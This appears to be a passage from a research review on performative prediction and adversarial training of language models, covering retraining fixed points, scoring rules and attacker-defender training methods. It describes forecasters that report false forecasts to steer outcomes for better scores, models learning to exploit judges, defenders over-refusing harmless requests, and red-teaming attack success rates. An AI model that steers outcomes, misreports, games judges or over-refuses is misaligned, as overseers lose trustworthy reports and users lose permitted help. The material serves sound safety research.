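In another of their examples, a model forecasts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more, and 1 if it is below ½. The loss is again the squared error. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining moves the forecast to 0. The outcome then becomes 1, retraining moves the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats. No forecast matches the outcome it produces, so there is no stable model. There is still an optimal model at θ = ½, with a loss of 0.25, while each retrained model has a loss of 1, the highest possible.

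The jump at ½ causes the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a result from the 1950s, due to Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon, that some public forecast must come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. The outcome can be plotted against the forecast in a square, with both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

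Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many parameters. A stable model exists if the distribution map has some finite sensitivity, however large, the loss is continuous and convex (a bowl that may have flat parts), and the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded. Without the bound, a stable model may not exist. For example, if the outcome is 1 + θ and forecasts have no upper limit, no forecast is stable, but if 10 is the highest forecast allowed, then 10 is stable. The result does not guarantee that retraining reaches a stable model. The example that alternates between −1 and 1 meets all the conditions, yet retraining never reaches the stable model at 0.

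Randomness can also solve the problem caused by a jump, as it did for the adversary that had to choose between two pseudo-inputs. A forecaster that picked at random between ½ and a number just below it would see outcomes of 0 and 1 equally often, so its forecasts would be right on average. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more general 2025 result by Juan Perdomo. When forecasts affect outcomes but not inputs, a stable solution is attainable under very mild assumptions, which don't include limited sensitivity. Perdomo also found that perfectly calibrated predictions may still have high performative risk.

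### How far the stable model is from the optimal one

If the loss is strongly convex, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

A model at a distance d from the stable one can shift the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most L_zεd. On the stable model's own data, moving that far raises the loss by at least γd²/2. The data shift can offset this increase only if d is at most 2L_zε/γ. For the coin, L_z and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual gap is 0.083, so the bound is rather loose.

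Sometimes the gap is zero. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a model that predicts the length of a trip from the weather, where a low forecast attracts traffic. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on a sunny day, rain adds 10, and each minute the forecast is above 30 keeps enough drivers away to save a quarter of a minute. A forecast of 38 minutes on rainy days is then exactly right. The stable model has no error for steering to reduce, unlike in the coin example, where some randomness remained.

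The bound may be too loose to be useful when L_z is large or γ is small. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite 2024 work showing that even for some simple distribution maps, stable and optimal models are far apart and retraining is provably suboptimal. The optimum can also be hard to find, because performative risk can be shaped like a dome instead of a bowl even when retraining converges.

### The credit-scoring simulation

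Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could alter three: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. The bank predicted default with logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight.

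After every release, each applicant lowered each of the three features by ε times its weight in the model, so features that raised the predicted risk went down and features that lowered it went up. These changes did not affect whether the applicant defaulted, so they were pure gaming. The bank then retrained on the altered records.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small, but not when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could alter, the stable model was close to the optimal one at a small ε, and the models oscillated at a large ε.

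The guarantee covered very little of this range. From the paper's figures, γ/β was at most about 0.027, so of the values tested only ε = 0.01 satisfied the theorem. At that setting, an applicant would change a feature with a weight of 0.1 by a thousandth of its standard deviation (its typical spread across applicants). At ε = 80, also tested, the change would be eight standard deviations, which is hard to imagine at a real bank. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small values of ε, although none of them met the condition the paper proved for it. A system may therefore converge well outside the proven range.

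The simulation is better evidence about the mathematics than about how borrowers behave. It used real records, but the researchers invented the applicants' reactions and assumed that every applicant knew the bank's exact weights and responded at once. They also treated the dataset as the whole population, which removed the sampling noise a real bank would face.

### What later work relaxes

A real bank sees a limited number of applicants between updates. The 2020 theory allowed for this, but the amount of data it required grew exponentially with the number of features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that retraining can converge even if the developer updates the model after every data point. They also compared releasing the model after each update with making many updates between releases. In their experiments, the first schedule generally worked better when feedback was weak, and the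 second worked better when feedback was strong. The second schedule also needs fewer releases but more data.

The loss of a neural network is usually not convex in its parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) addressed this by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not directly to its parameters. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. But they needed a stricter condition on the data, because their measure of distance becomes infinite if releasing one model produces data that could never occur under another. They proved that retraining converges to unique stable predictions when the set of available functions is convex, and otherwise only to a small neighbourhood around a stable model.

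Their example of a suitable response is a social media user who edits a post after an automatic filter rejects it. Other researchers have dropped the convexity assumption. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Li and Wai (2024) show convergence to points where the gradient on the model's own data is small, which is weaker than stability. A 2025 paper extends convergence to gradient clipping, a common way to limit the size of each update in neural network training.

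Brown and colleagues (2022) let the next distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the new model, as when loan applicants can change their finances only a little each month. Their fixed point is a pair of a model and a distribution that no longer changes while that model is in use. Retraining converges to such a pair if the new distribution is not too sensitive to either the model or the old distribution. When several developers' models affect the same people, similar conditions can still ensure convergence, but Piliouras and Yu (2023) found that the dynamics can also become chaotic.

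These methods are all ways to find a stable model. To find the optimal one, developers must anticipate how the data will shift. The gradient of performative risk has two parts. The first is how the loss changes when the model changes and the data stay the same, and the second is how the loss changes because the data move. Repeated gradient descent uses only the first part and treats the data as given, which programmers call a *stop-gradient*. At the coin's stable point, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1, so a developer who included both would keep raising θ until it reached 0.333.

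Ordinary adversarial training also leaves out the second part. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it equivalent to repeated gradient descent, with the attacked inputs as the distribution the model brings about. It therefore trains the model to do well against the attacks it provokes, but not to influence which attacks those are.

Developers need a model of the distribution map to calculate the second part. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe methods that assume a general form for the map and estimate its details from past releases. If the assumed form is right, these methods can converge much faster than repeated gradient descent. Another approach optimizes for the worst case among all maps close to the estimated one, which protects against errors in the estimate. A third assumes little about the map beyond limited sensitivity and gathers information through real deployments of different models.

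### Which assumptions fail for large language models

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has built a distribution map by recording what happened after real releases. We therefore can't look up the sensitivity of ChatGPT's users and compare it with γ/β, but we can compare the theory's assumptions with how developers build and release language models.

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. So if the best network has two different neurons in the same layer, there are at least two best networks, while a strongly convex loss allows only one. It makes more sense to ask whether a language model's outputs converge under retraining, as Mofakhami and colleagues do.

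Their conditions also fit language models poorly. They require a limit on how steeply the loss changes with the predictions. The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next word, and its slope grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Developers could fix this by keeping probabilities above some minimum. The condition on the data is harder to meet, because an attacker may respond to a release with a kind of input that nobody would otherwise have written.

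A more basic problem is that sensitivity compares the change in the data with the distance between two sets of parameters, but successive language models often differ in size or design, so that distance may not exist. Measuring the difference in outputs instead would help, since few users know anything about the parameters. Even then, the data may change abruptly. If a developer cancels any release whose forecast misconduct is above a threshold, actual misconduct may jump from none to a lot when the forecast drops below the threshold, as in the example that alternates between 0 and 1.

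The assumption of no memory is also unrealistic, because published jailbreaks and text written by old models stay on the web. If the same model were released again two years later, it would probably receive different inputs. Theories with memory can handle this in principle, but only if the past has limited influence. For generative models that train partly on their own output, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

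Retraining also needs a new set of data every round, so Kehrenberg and colleagues think it is a practical route to a stable point only when developers can simulate the response cheaply. A language model's developer gets one real round per release and usually changes much more than the data between releases. Having so few rounds may not matter much if feedback is weak, since the coin was within 1% of its stable value after three rounds.

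The conditions are sufficient for convergence, but a system may converge without meeting them, as the credit simulation suggests, so none of this proves that the loop around language models is unstable. Changed inputs also had only a modest effect on OpenAI's forecasts, which suggests that feedback from ordinary users is weak, though feedback from attackers may not be.

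## Which fixed point does a forecaster settle on, and can it be a harmful one?

When feedback is strong, several different forecasts may be self-fulfilling, and retraining can end at any of them. This is a problem for the overseer in relaxed adversarial training, because a forecast of trouble can be as self-fulfilling as a forecast of safety.

### Three forecasts that come true

Suppose an overseer forecasts the probability p that attackers will mount a large, organized campaign against a new model in its first month, and the developers publish the figure. A high figure tells attackers that the model is worth attacking, while a low one attracts little attention. Let the true probability, once the figure is public, be

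f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

The formula is invented, but it has a plausible shape. The true probability stays between 10% and 90% whatever the overseer says, and it is most sensitive to changes in the forecast near 50%. Three forecasts match the true probability that results from them, at about 15%, exactly 50%, and about 85%.

Suppose the developers release a series of similar models, and each time the overseer replaces its old forecast with the true probability that followed. Starting from 0.4, the forecasts go 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.31 and so on down to 0.15. Starting from 0.6, they go 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.69 and so on up to 0.85. The forecasts move away from 0.50 because the slope of f there is 1.2, so a small gap between the forecast and that fixed point grows by about 20% each round. They settle at 0.15 or 0.85 because the slope at those points is 0.6, so a small gap shrinks by about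 40% each round. An overseer that starts at exactly 0.50 would stay there, but any error would send it towards one of the other two fixed points.

Accuracy doesn't help developers choose between the outer points. When a forecast p matches the true probability, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.125 at both outer points and 0.25 in the middle. An overseer that settles at 0.85 has as good a record as one that settles at 0.15, although attackers mount almost six times as many campaigns. If the response were slightly different and the outer points were 0.2 and 0.9, their expected squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.09, so accuracy would favour the worse outcome.

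*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The forecasts that match the resulting probability of a run are 10%, 60% and 90%. Here too, the squared error is the same at 10% and 90%.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually false

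So far the overseer has only corrected its forecast towards what happened. A forecaster that instead chooses its forecast to get the best possible score usually doesn't end at a fixed point.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. Squared error is one such rule (with lower scores being better), and the loss that developers use to train language models on text is another. If the true probability is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

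(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, so it should report p = q. If q = f(p), it can also reduce the second part by making the event more predictable, as the optimal model did with the biased coin.

At a fixed point, the first part of the expected error is zero. A small change in the forecast barely raises it but can noticeably lower the second part. In the example, lowering the forecast from 0.15 initially reduces the expected error by about 0.004 per percentage point. The overseer reduces its expected error by lowering its forecast to about 0.03, where the true probability is 0.10.

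| Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.125 |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.097 |

Forecasts of 0.03 and 0.97 are both false, but they tie for the best score, so the score still gives no reason to choose the outcome with fewer attacks.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which honest reporting is the only best strategy when forecasts don't affect the outcome. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a world where that probability is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. They also show that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point,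 leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Sometimes the best-scoring forecast is also the most harmful. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can match the resulting risk, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. With this forecast, the expected squared error is 0.13 and 90% of these patients die.

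### How far off such a forecast can be

With two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast satisfies a simple equation, provided that f is smooth and the forecast is not at 0 or 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

Here f′(p) is the slope of f at p, which measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The forecaster exaggerates away from ½, and does so more when it has more influence. For the coin, where the slope was 0.2, the equation correctly gives the optimal model's error of 6.7 percentage points.

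More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error by the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by a quantity that depends on the scoring rule. For the squared-error scoring rule with two outcomes, a slope of at most 0.2 keeps the error within 10 percentage points, and a slope of at most 0.5 keeps it within 25. In their simulations with linear responses, the largest errors reached the bound for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the largest errors were smaller, because the outcome follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme forecast is nearly accurate.

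With two outcomes, developers can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must reward precision far more at some probabilities than at others, by a ratio that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A model trained on such a rule could forecast very poorly wherever the reward for precision is small. If several fixed points exist, the rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain level, which grows with the forecaster's influence.

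They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with randomly generated linear responses. They ran 1,000 cases and stopped 52 that had not finished within two minutes. In the other 948, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the distribution it produced and 0.152 from the fixed point, on a scale where forecasts certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart. The general bound on the error exceeded the actual error by 0.404 on average. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the forecast's influence did. These random responses don't resemble any particular deployment, so the figures mainly show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

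### Why a stop-gradient leads to fixed points

All these errors arise because the forecaster optimizes the outcome along with the forecast. In a companion forum post, Treutlein and Hudson study training with a stop-gradient, which treats the outcome as given.

Suppose the current forecast is p and the true probability that follows is f(p). If f(p) is held constant, a strictly proper scoring rule gives its best score only to a forecast equal to f(p). The forecaster therefore has a reason to change the forecast unless p = f(p), so the resting points are exactly the fixed points. For squared error, each training step moves the forecast in proportion to f(p) − p. In the attack example, the forecast falls from 0.4 and rises from 0.6.

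Small steps that start near a fixed point converge to it if the slope there is below 1, even if that slope is steeply negative. This is why the halfway corrections to the traffic forecast worked.

Several common training methods treat the outcome as given:

- **Training on historical data.** The model can't change past outcomes, so it gains nothing by learning to influence them.
- **Gradient steps on observed outcomes.** The model makes a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and training adjusts the forecast towards the result. The calculation ignores that a different forecast might have led to a different result. Averaging over a batch of results, or over past results, doesn't change this.
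- **No-regret learning.** The developer compares the model's forecasts with the best ones it could have made for the events that its own forecasts brought about. Treutlein and Hudson show that its average regret goes to zero exactly when its average forecasting error does.

Other methods remove the protection. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning treats the forecast as an action and reinforces forecasts that score well, including those that scored well because they changed the outcome. Q-learning also favours such forecasts, because it estimates the score each possible forecast would receive and chooses the one with the highest estimate. A developer can also remove the protection by accident, for example by training every model in a large search with a stop-gradient but keeping the settings that produced the lowest total error. This selects for settings whose models make events easier to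 predict, even though no single training step rewards doing so.

In Hubinger's scheme, developers may reward the adversary for proposals with high penalties. If they do so by reinforcement learning, and the overseer accounts for the proposal's own effects, the adversary could learn to favour proposals that make themselves more likely.

A model trained only on historical data may later make forecasts that it knows people will act on. Treutlein and Hudson think it may try to match its forecasts to its beliefs, in which case it can settle only on a fixed point. Hudson's later paper lists this situation among four ways a model could come to influence outcomes for the sake of its score, since the model may instead have learned to seek good scores by any means that work. Both habits produce the same forecasts during training, so the historical data can't show which one the model has learned. The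 other three ways involve a model that searches over possible forecasts for the best score, selection by something other than gradient descent (such as competition between companies), and training methods that don't use gradients.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

Another approach is to change the question so that the forecast no longer affects the answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above ½. With distancing there are few cases, and without it there are many, so no single forecast can come true. But a forecaster can correctly say "many cases without distancing, few cases with it", whatever the policymakers decide.

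The method works if the condition *separates* the forecast from the outcome, meaning that the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and no hidden factor affects both the condition and the outcome. If the forecast itself frightened citizens into staying at home, conditioning on official policy would not be enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that when developers know only which variables can affect which others, separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. They acknowledge that separation may be hard to justify in practice.

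The overseer can naturally condition its forecast on the model that developers finally release, as in "if the developers release this model, it will receive these inputs." If the forecast affects deployment only by shaping training, it has no further effect on the inputs once the model is fixed. This fails if an executive cancels the release after reading the forecast, or if attackers read it. The overseer would also have to forecast the inputs for every model that training might produce, which is difficult because it amounts to knowing the whole distribution map.

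Separation guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that the forecaster will report it. Suppose a manager always picks whichever of two plans has the better forecast. Plan A succeeds 50% of the time and Plan B 25%. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the manager chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, and the expected error falls to 0.1875 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The manager never tries A, so the false forecast goes undetected. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, prove that ordinary scoring rules can't reliably produce honest conditional forecasts when there are no limits on how people may respond to them.

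They offer two ways around this result. In the first, the manager pays the forecaster according to how well the chosen plan turns out, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then wants the better plan to be chosen, but the manager must assign a value to every outcome in advance. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes could change the manager's values or ability to report them.

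The other solution is to score only the part of the error that comes from a wrong forecast. For squared error, this means subtracting an estimate of q(1 − q), so that the forecaster gains nothing from making events more predictable. This works even without separation, as long as a correct forecast exists. In the attack example, all three fixed points would receive a perfect score of zero, and the false forecasts of 0.03 and 0.97 would do worse. The score would reward the overseer for honesty, but not for choosing 0.15 over 0.85. The estimate needs at least two outcomes that followed the same forecast, and an event that either happens or doesn't after a single release provides only one.

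### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the incentive to steer by using at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If the manager chooses a plan that is easier to predict, all the forecasters' accuracy improves equally and none of their scores rise.

In the two-plan example, the manager considers only the most favourable forecast for each plan. Suppose both forecasters claim that Plan A has a 20% chance, so the manager chooses B and both receive a score of zero. If one forecaster instead honestly gives A a 50% chance, the manager chooses A. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.09. The joint lie therefore can't last. One forecaster also can't mislead the manager alone, because the other's honest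 forecast for A still counts.

Hudson proves that under this arrangement the manager takes the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. The forecasters also report honestly on that action. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, but only a weak reason to be honest about them. If the manager sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions, the incentive for honesty extends to those too. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

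The main assumption is that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one doesn't, another can gain by lying. Suppose a manager averages two forecasts. One forecaster knows nothing and gives both plans a 50% chance, while the other knows that the true chances are 50% for A and 25% for B. If the informed forecaster is honest, the averages are 50% for A and 37.5% for B, so the manager chooses A and the informed forecaster scores zero. If it claims that A has no chance, A's average falls to 25%, the manager chooses B, and the informed forecaster gains 0.0625. Using copies of one model should help, since copies have similar knowledge.

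The manager must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, so the forecasts can still influence which meal the diner orders.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions that were forecast to have good outcomes. Hudson let training take into account how forecasts affected decisions, to give models every opportunity to learn to steer those decisions.

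Models trained without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. But their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and so did the decision-maker's results. This happened both when a model competed against an identical copy and when random variation made the two sets of forecasts differ. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

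In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between differing forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than a stop-gradient did, while competition between identical copies did about as well as the stop-gradient. The reason for the difference is unclear. Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The 2025 version suggests instead that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get a neglected action chosen. The results held under several other scoring and decision rules, but nobody knows yet whether they carry over to large models whose forecasters have different information.

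### Are fixed points safer than optimized outcomes?

Treutlein and Hudson prefer a forecaster with a stop-gradient to one that maximizes its score. The stop-gradient forecaster reports what it believes, so people can base decisions on its forecasts. The fixed point it reaches depends on its starting point and on details of the training procedure, not on a goal of its own. This seems less dangerous than having a capable system select the future that best serves its goals.

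Another reason to expect fixed points to be fairly good is that people who can prevent a harm, and want to, will do so when it is forecast, so the forecast won't come true. In the hospital example, a forecast of 90% mortality is not a fixed point because doctors would respond to it.

A system that keeps revising its forecast until one comes true discards every warning that prevents the harm it predicts. The forecast it settles on may describe a good outcome, or a harm that people can't prevent, don't recognize, or cause by reacting to the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson accept that searching for a fixed point may itself optimize outcomes, with bad consequences, and they consider it safest to ask only about things the forecaster can't influence. The danger is probably greater when the forecast is a long, detailed text instead of a single number, because there are far more ways for a text to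 persuade readers to make it true.

Leaving the choice to chance is not very reassuring either. If the starting forecast in the attack example is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the overseer has a 50% chance of ending at 0.85. In the bank example, the same procedure has a 40% chance of ending at a forecast of 90% risk, because every start above 0.6 leads there.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a forecaster that reports fixed points only when there is exactly one and it is desirable. If the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, that can guarantee a single fixed point, but not that it is desirable. For example, if the true probability of an attack were 0.8 + 0.1p, where p is the forecast probability, the only forecast that matched the true probability would be about 0.89, and every honest method in this section would lead to it.

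## What happens when an attacker and a model are trained against each other?

Developers who train language models against attackers today mostly do so in rounds, without forecasting the attacks. In each round, the attacker, either a person or another model, looks for failures in the latest version. This is still a loop, because each side's training changes what the other faces, but all of it happens before release.

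### Why the two sides can go in circles

Training an attacker and a model against each other is a two-player game. Its fixed points are equilibria, where neither player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. A version of the game matching pennies shows why training may never reach one.

Suppose an attacker has two methods, A and B, and a defender can guard against only one at a time. An attack succeeds if the defender is guarding against the other method. If the attacker uses A with probability x and the defender guards against A with probability y, the chance of success is

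S = x + y − 2xy.

The only equilibrium is x = y = ½, where half of all attacks succeed. In simple gradient play, both players move a little in whichever direction currently helps them:

new x = x + 0.1(1 − 2y), and new y = y + 0.1(2x − 1).

Say the attacker starts by using A 60% of the time, while the defender splits its effort evenly between A and B. The defender responds by guarding more against A, and after eight rounds it does so 62% of the time, while the attacker has returned to an even split. Because A is now well guarded, the attacker keeps shifting towards B, and the defender follows. After 32 rounds they have gone once around the equilibrium, and the attacker uses A 69% of the time, further from an even split than when it started. If the players take turns instead, so that the defender sees the attacker's latest move before making its own, they still circle the equilibrium, but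 the circle neither grows nor shrinks.

Over those 32 rounds, the attacker used A 50% of the time on average and the defender guarded against A 49% of the time, so their average strategies were close to the equilibrium even while the players moved away from it. Making each update a tenth as large helps less than averaging. The distance from the equilibrium then grows by about 6% per circle instead of 87%, but each circle takes ten times as many rounds and the players still don't converge.

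The attacker and the model do converge if something keeps pulling them back toward a fixed point. If each round also moves both players 5% of the way back to an even split, their distance from it shrinks by about 3% per round. Developers of language models often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which adds the kind of curvature that made retraining converge. Developers can also keep a pool of past attackers. A defender that trains against old A-attackers as well as new B-attackers is less likely to weaken its defense against A.

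The players can also move in order, with the attacker leading and the defender following. The attacker knows that the defender will respond fully to whatever it does, so favouring A would only make the defender guard against A. The attacker's chance of success is then the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is highest at ½, so it has no reason to circle. *MAGIC* (2026) uses this order to train language models. It freezes the attacker while the defender learns to respond, then updates the attacker, anticipating how the defender will react.

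Matching pennies assumes that the defender can't guard against both methods at once. A large model may be able to learn both defences and keep them, in which case training wouldn't circle between them. Circling is more likely if the model forgets old defences, or if it can block one kind of attack only by handling other requests worse.

### Early tests with human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to make a system almost never fail at a simple task. One model continued a short story by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds, first with examples contractors wrote by hand, then with automatic paraphrases of those, and finally with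 examples contractors wrote using a special editing tool. After each round, they trained a new classifier on the data from all rounds so far.

Adversarial training raised the time contractors needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The final classifier resisted attacks written against earlier versions, so old weaknesses had not returned. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses had mostly been there from the start. We would expect this if training removes failures one after another, although keeping the old attacks probably made forgetting less likely.

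The contractors could adjust their attacks to the finished classifier's scores, so the test included attackers who responded to the new model. But they used the same tool as in the last round of training. Redwood Research's later post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, said that the classifier was not truly robust. One researcher found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' examples. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of attacks, and many contractors kept using the same simple tactics. More frequent updates might have forced them to find new ones.

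Adversarial training didn't reduce ordinary failures either. On a test set drawn without attacks, every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the test couldn't detect a small improvement, but it showed no sign of a large one.

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* whether developers could prepare for attacks they had not yet seen. They used a public dataset in which people had attacked a series of models over three rounds. The models had to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The researchers trained a model on the first round and on synthetic attacks from a generator that had learned to imitate that round, then tested the model on the later rounds.

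Training on the first-round attacks without synthetic ones gave 32.5% accuracy on the second round and 29.4% on the third, when guessing would get about a third right. Adding synthetic attacks from the better of two imitation methods for each round raised accuracy to 43.4% and 40.2%. Robustness therefore carried over to later attacks, but the model still got most of them wrong. On a second task, detecting hate speech, the gains on later rounds were small enough to be due to chance.

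Adding synthetic attacks from a popular word-swapping program to the training data reduced accuracy on the first round from 44.1% to 24.1%, even though the model had also trained on real attacks from that round. Poorly chosen new attacks can therefore bring old failures back. The imitation methods improved accuracy on the first round but made the model worse at the ordinary tasks it had learned before the attacks.

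On a standard measure of similarity, the word-swapping attacks were closer to the second-round attacks than those from one of the imitation methods were, yet the imitated attacks were much more useful for training. A forecast of future attacks can therefore score well on that measure and still be poor training data.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their test. The later attackers had tried to fool other models, and they had finished before the new model existed. The study therefore measures how well imitating past attacks prepares a model for later ones, but not how attackers would respond to the new model.

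### Training two language models together

More recently, researchers have had language models play both roles, which makes many more rounds practical. In a 2025 method called Self-RedTeam, a single model writes attacks and defends against them, and whatever one role gains, the other loses. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues object to both choices in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first released in December 2025). They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender, and that if the attacker wins whenever the defender's answer is bad, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish.

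AdvGame uses two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning. It succeeds if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A third model picks the better of two answers, and the attacker and defender both learn from its choices at every step. Each player's update treats the other's behaviour as fixed, as a stop-gradient does, although the attacker looks ahead slightly by training against the better of two answers from the defender. The models that write the training attacks and answers are moving averages of each player's recent versions.

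The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a defender built from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three public benchmarks.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, but the attacker doesn't learn better attacks | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
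| AdvGame without averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Most of the improvement over the original model occurred even when the attacker didn't improve. Letting it improve made little difference on HarmBench but halved the number of successful attacks on WildJailbreak. Averaging mattered much more, and Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it the models may overfit to recent changes. That is consistent with what happens in matching pennies, but they didn't show that the models had been cycling.

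Some of Self-RedTeam's disadvantage comes from how it scores answers. A version of AdvGame that used numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does, let through 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7% of attacks on the three benchmarks, so separate models and different goals explain only part of the gap. In another test, where the judge rated one answer at a time instead of comparing two, the training curves looked better but the defender was less safe, probably because the models had learned to exploit the judge. An overseer's acceptability check could be exploited in the same way.

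Other work still favours a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also has one model play both attacker and defender, argues that this setup stabilizes training and prevents both scores from rising together.

Paulus and colleagues also let three existing automated attack methods adapt to the finished defender. Two that write readable text succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model. The third, which produces unreadable text and needs access to the model's internals, succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than its 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. The researchers had deliberately left such attacks out of training. The defender therefore resisted some new adaptive attackers, but was less robust to attacks unlike those in training.

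However, a defender built from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with only 69.9% of requests on one benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 98.8% before training. It did slightly better than before on a second benchmark. Part of its apparent safety may simply be a greater readiness to refuse.

### Alternating updates and narrowing attacks

Paulus and colleagues found training unstable with GRPO, a method that makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average scores. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft got GRPO to work in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) by giving the attacker a head start and then alternating training between the two models every ten steps. At first the attacker usually won. Then the defender improved, and both models' rewards fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps.

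To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed one part at a time and ran each test with three random starts. Alternating between attacker and defender every step instead of every ten raised successful attacks on HarmBench from 4.9% to 6.0%, and on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 22.9%. Both changes were smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the attacker's head start raised the figures to 7.1% and 32.1%, though the second varied widely. Without that head start, the defender dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. These runs stopped at 300 steps, before the rewards in the main example had settled, so they are weak evidence of where longer training would end.

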